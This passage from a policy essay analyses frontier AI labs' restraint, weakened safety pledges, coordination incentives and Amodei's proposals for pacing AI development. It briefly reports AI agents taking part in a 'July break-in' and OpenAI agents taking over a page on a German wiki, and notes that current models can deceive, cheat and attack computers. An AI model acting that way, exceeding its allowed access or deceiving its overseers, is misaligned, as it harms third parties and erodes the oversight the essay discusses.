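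The argument against unilateral restraint is weakest when a lab has a clear lead. Suppose a lab could build a dangerous capability in January and its nearest rival could do so in July. If the lab holds back for a year, the capability arrives six months later than it would have. If the rival could build it in February, the same year of restraint delays it by only one month. Restraint by a lab in third place would not delay the capability's first appearance at all. A wide lead also makes restraint easier, because the lab can lose some time and still be ahead.

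Restraint can matter for longer if rivals would copy the method. If a rival would need 18 months to develop a method independently but only 6 after seeing it succeed elsewhere, a lab that declines to use it can delay the rival by up to a year. Much of that delay would disappear if the lab announced that its pilots had cut training costs by 15%.

Even a weaker lab has some influence over a norm that nobody has broken, because it could be the first to break it. This is true even of a lab in fourth place, which cannot delay a capability that three others already have. While every major lab keeps its models' reasoning readable, a manager who wants to abandon the practice has to defend being the first. Once one lab has abandoned it, the manager can point to that lab. The main worry about Astra's reported use of looping was that it would set such a precedent.

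Restraint also reduces the risk from the lab's own models, whatever its rivals do. Most of the agents in the July break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Keeping that model away from tools would have prevented much of the harm.

### Pledges that labs have weakened

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". The institute ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

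The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the seven reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have given higher grades. But the evidence that the pledges changed doesn't depend on the grades. Anthropic's original policy promised a pause if safeguards were not ready, while the February 2026 version makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

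Anthropic's stated reason, that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace, is fairly convincing when rivals are close behind. It is weaker when Anthropic has a clear lead, because the company would then lose little influence by pausing briefly. In his November essay, Amodei gave broader reasons for opposing a pause in AI development. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that delay would sacrifice great benefits, and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

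A conditional promise may be more honest than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. But if every lab promises to slow down only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without slowing down. The February policy also leaves Anthropic to judge whether its competitors have done enough, and it can't easily see inside their data centres.

### What coordination would add

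A simple example shows how much a lab's decision depends on trust. The table gives invented numbers for the value one lab places on each outcome, with higher numbers better. In this example, the lab most wants everyone to slow down and least wants to slow down alone.

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 10 | 2 |
| Lab keeps racing | 8 | 6 |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 2 + 8*p* on average and racing is worth 6 + 2*p*. The lab should slow down only if *p* is above two thirds. Inspections could make it that confident. A legal penalty that took 3 points from any lab that raced would lower the threshold to one sixth, and would also give the rival a reason to slow down. If the lab valued getting ahead of a slower rival at 12 instead of 8, it should race even if it were certain the rival would slow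 down, and only a penalty or another change in incentives would work.

Scientific American reports that Anthropic had floated a similar idea in June 2026, a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development that was loosely modelled on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

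The next month, people outside Anthropic joined the call in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

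The letter did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party, rather than a pause itself. The letter is therefore good evidence that the signatories agree the tools are missing. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use them. That agreement would be harder to reach because each lab would lose a different amount.

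In September Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs should slow down. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

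His plan began with evaluators from outside organisations working inside each lab with access similar to an employee's. They would examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the lab was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Outsiders have good reason to want such access, since Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

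Amodei also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with agreements with authoritarian governments to be sought afterward. He noted that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even when they believe the public would benefit.

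Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

The US government has shown that it can hold back individual models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its abilities. These interventions controlled who could use finished models but did not stop either lab from using its models to develop the next ones. The government had also published few rules that labs could have used to plan ahead.

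### Amodei's November proposals and their critics

Amodei's November essay outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help develop the next one. According to VandeHei and Allen, he also suggested letting the government stop a lab from training or releasing a model, because he thinks some companies will comply only if the law requires it.

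Under his plan, states could still pass stronger rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on the same day would apply to all labs, which would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. A threshold could stop a lab for much longer than a wait would, but only if everyone agreed on how to measure the capability and what counted as proof. A wait is easy to check from a calendar and usage logs, and it applies to every new model, however safe it seems.

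David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large labs can absorb but developers of many small custom models cannot. For example, a $10 million audit would take 2% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, but only 0.02% if it earns $50 billion.

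Others are suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before its June call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when he proposed slowing down. A general slowdown could help the leader keep its position.

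These are good reasons for legislators not to let Anthropic write the rules, but not all of the proposals would favour the company. The wait would delay the most advanced lab more than its followers. If the leader's newest model makes research five times faster and a smaller rival's makes it twice as fast, a 60-day wait delays the leader's next model by 48 days and the rival's by 30. Embedded evaluators would also expose the leader's failures.

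The fixed costs of audits are a more serious problem, but a law could exempt small developers. California's law uses a revenue threshold to exempt them from its heaviest duties. Too broad an exemption would create a different risk. Safety advocates have long warned that people can download smaller models and strip out their safeguards. The power to block training could protect existing labs from competition most if officials used it without clear criteria, because a new company might run out of money while waiting for permission. A law that gave the government this power would therefore need published standards, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.
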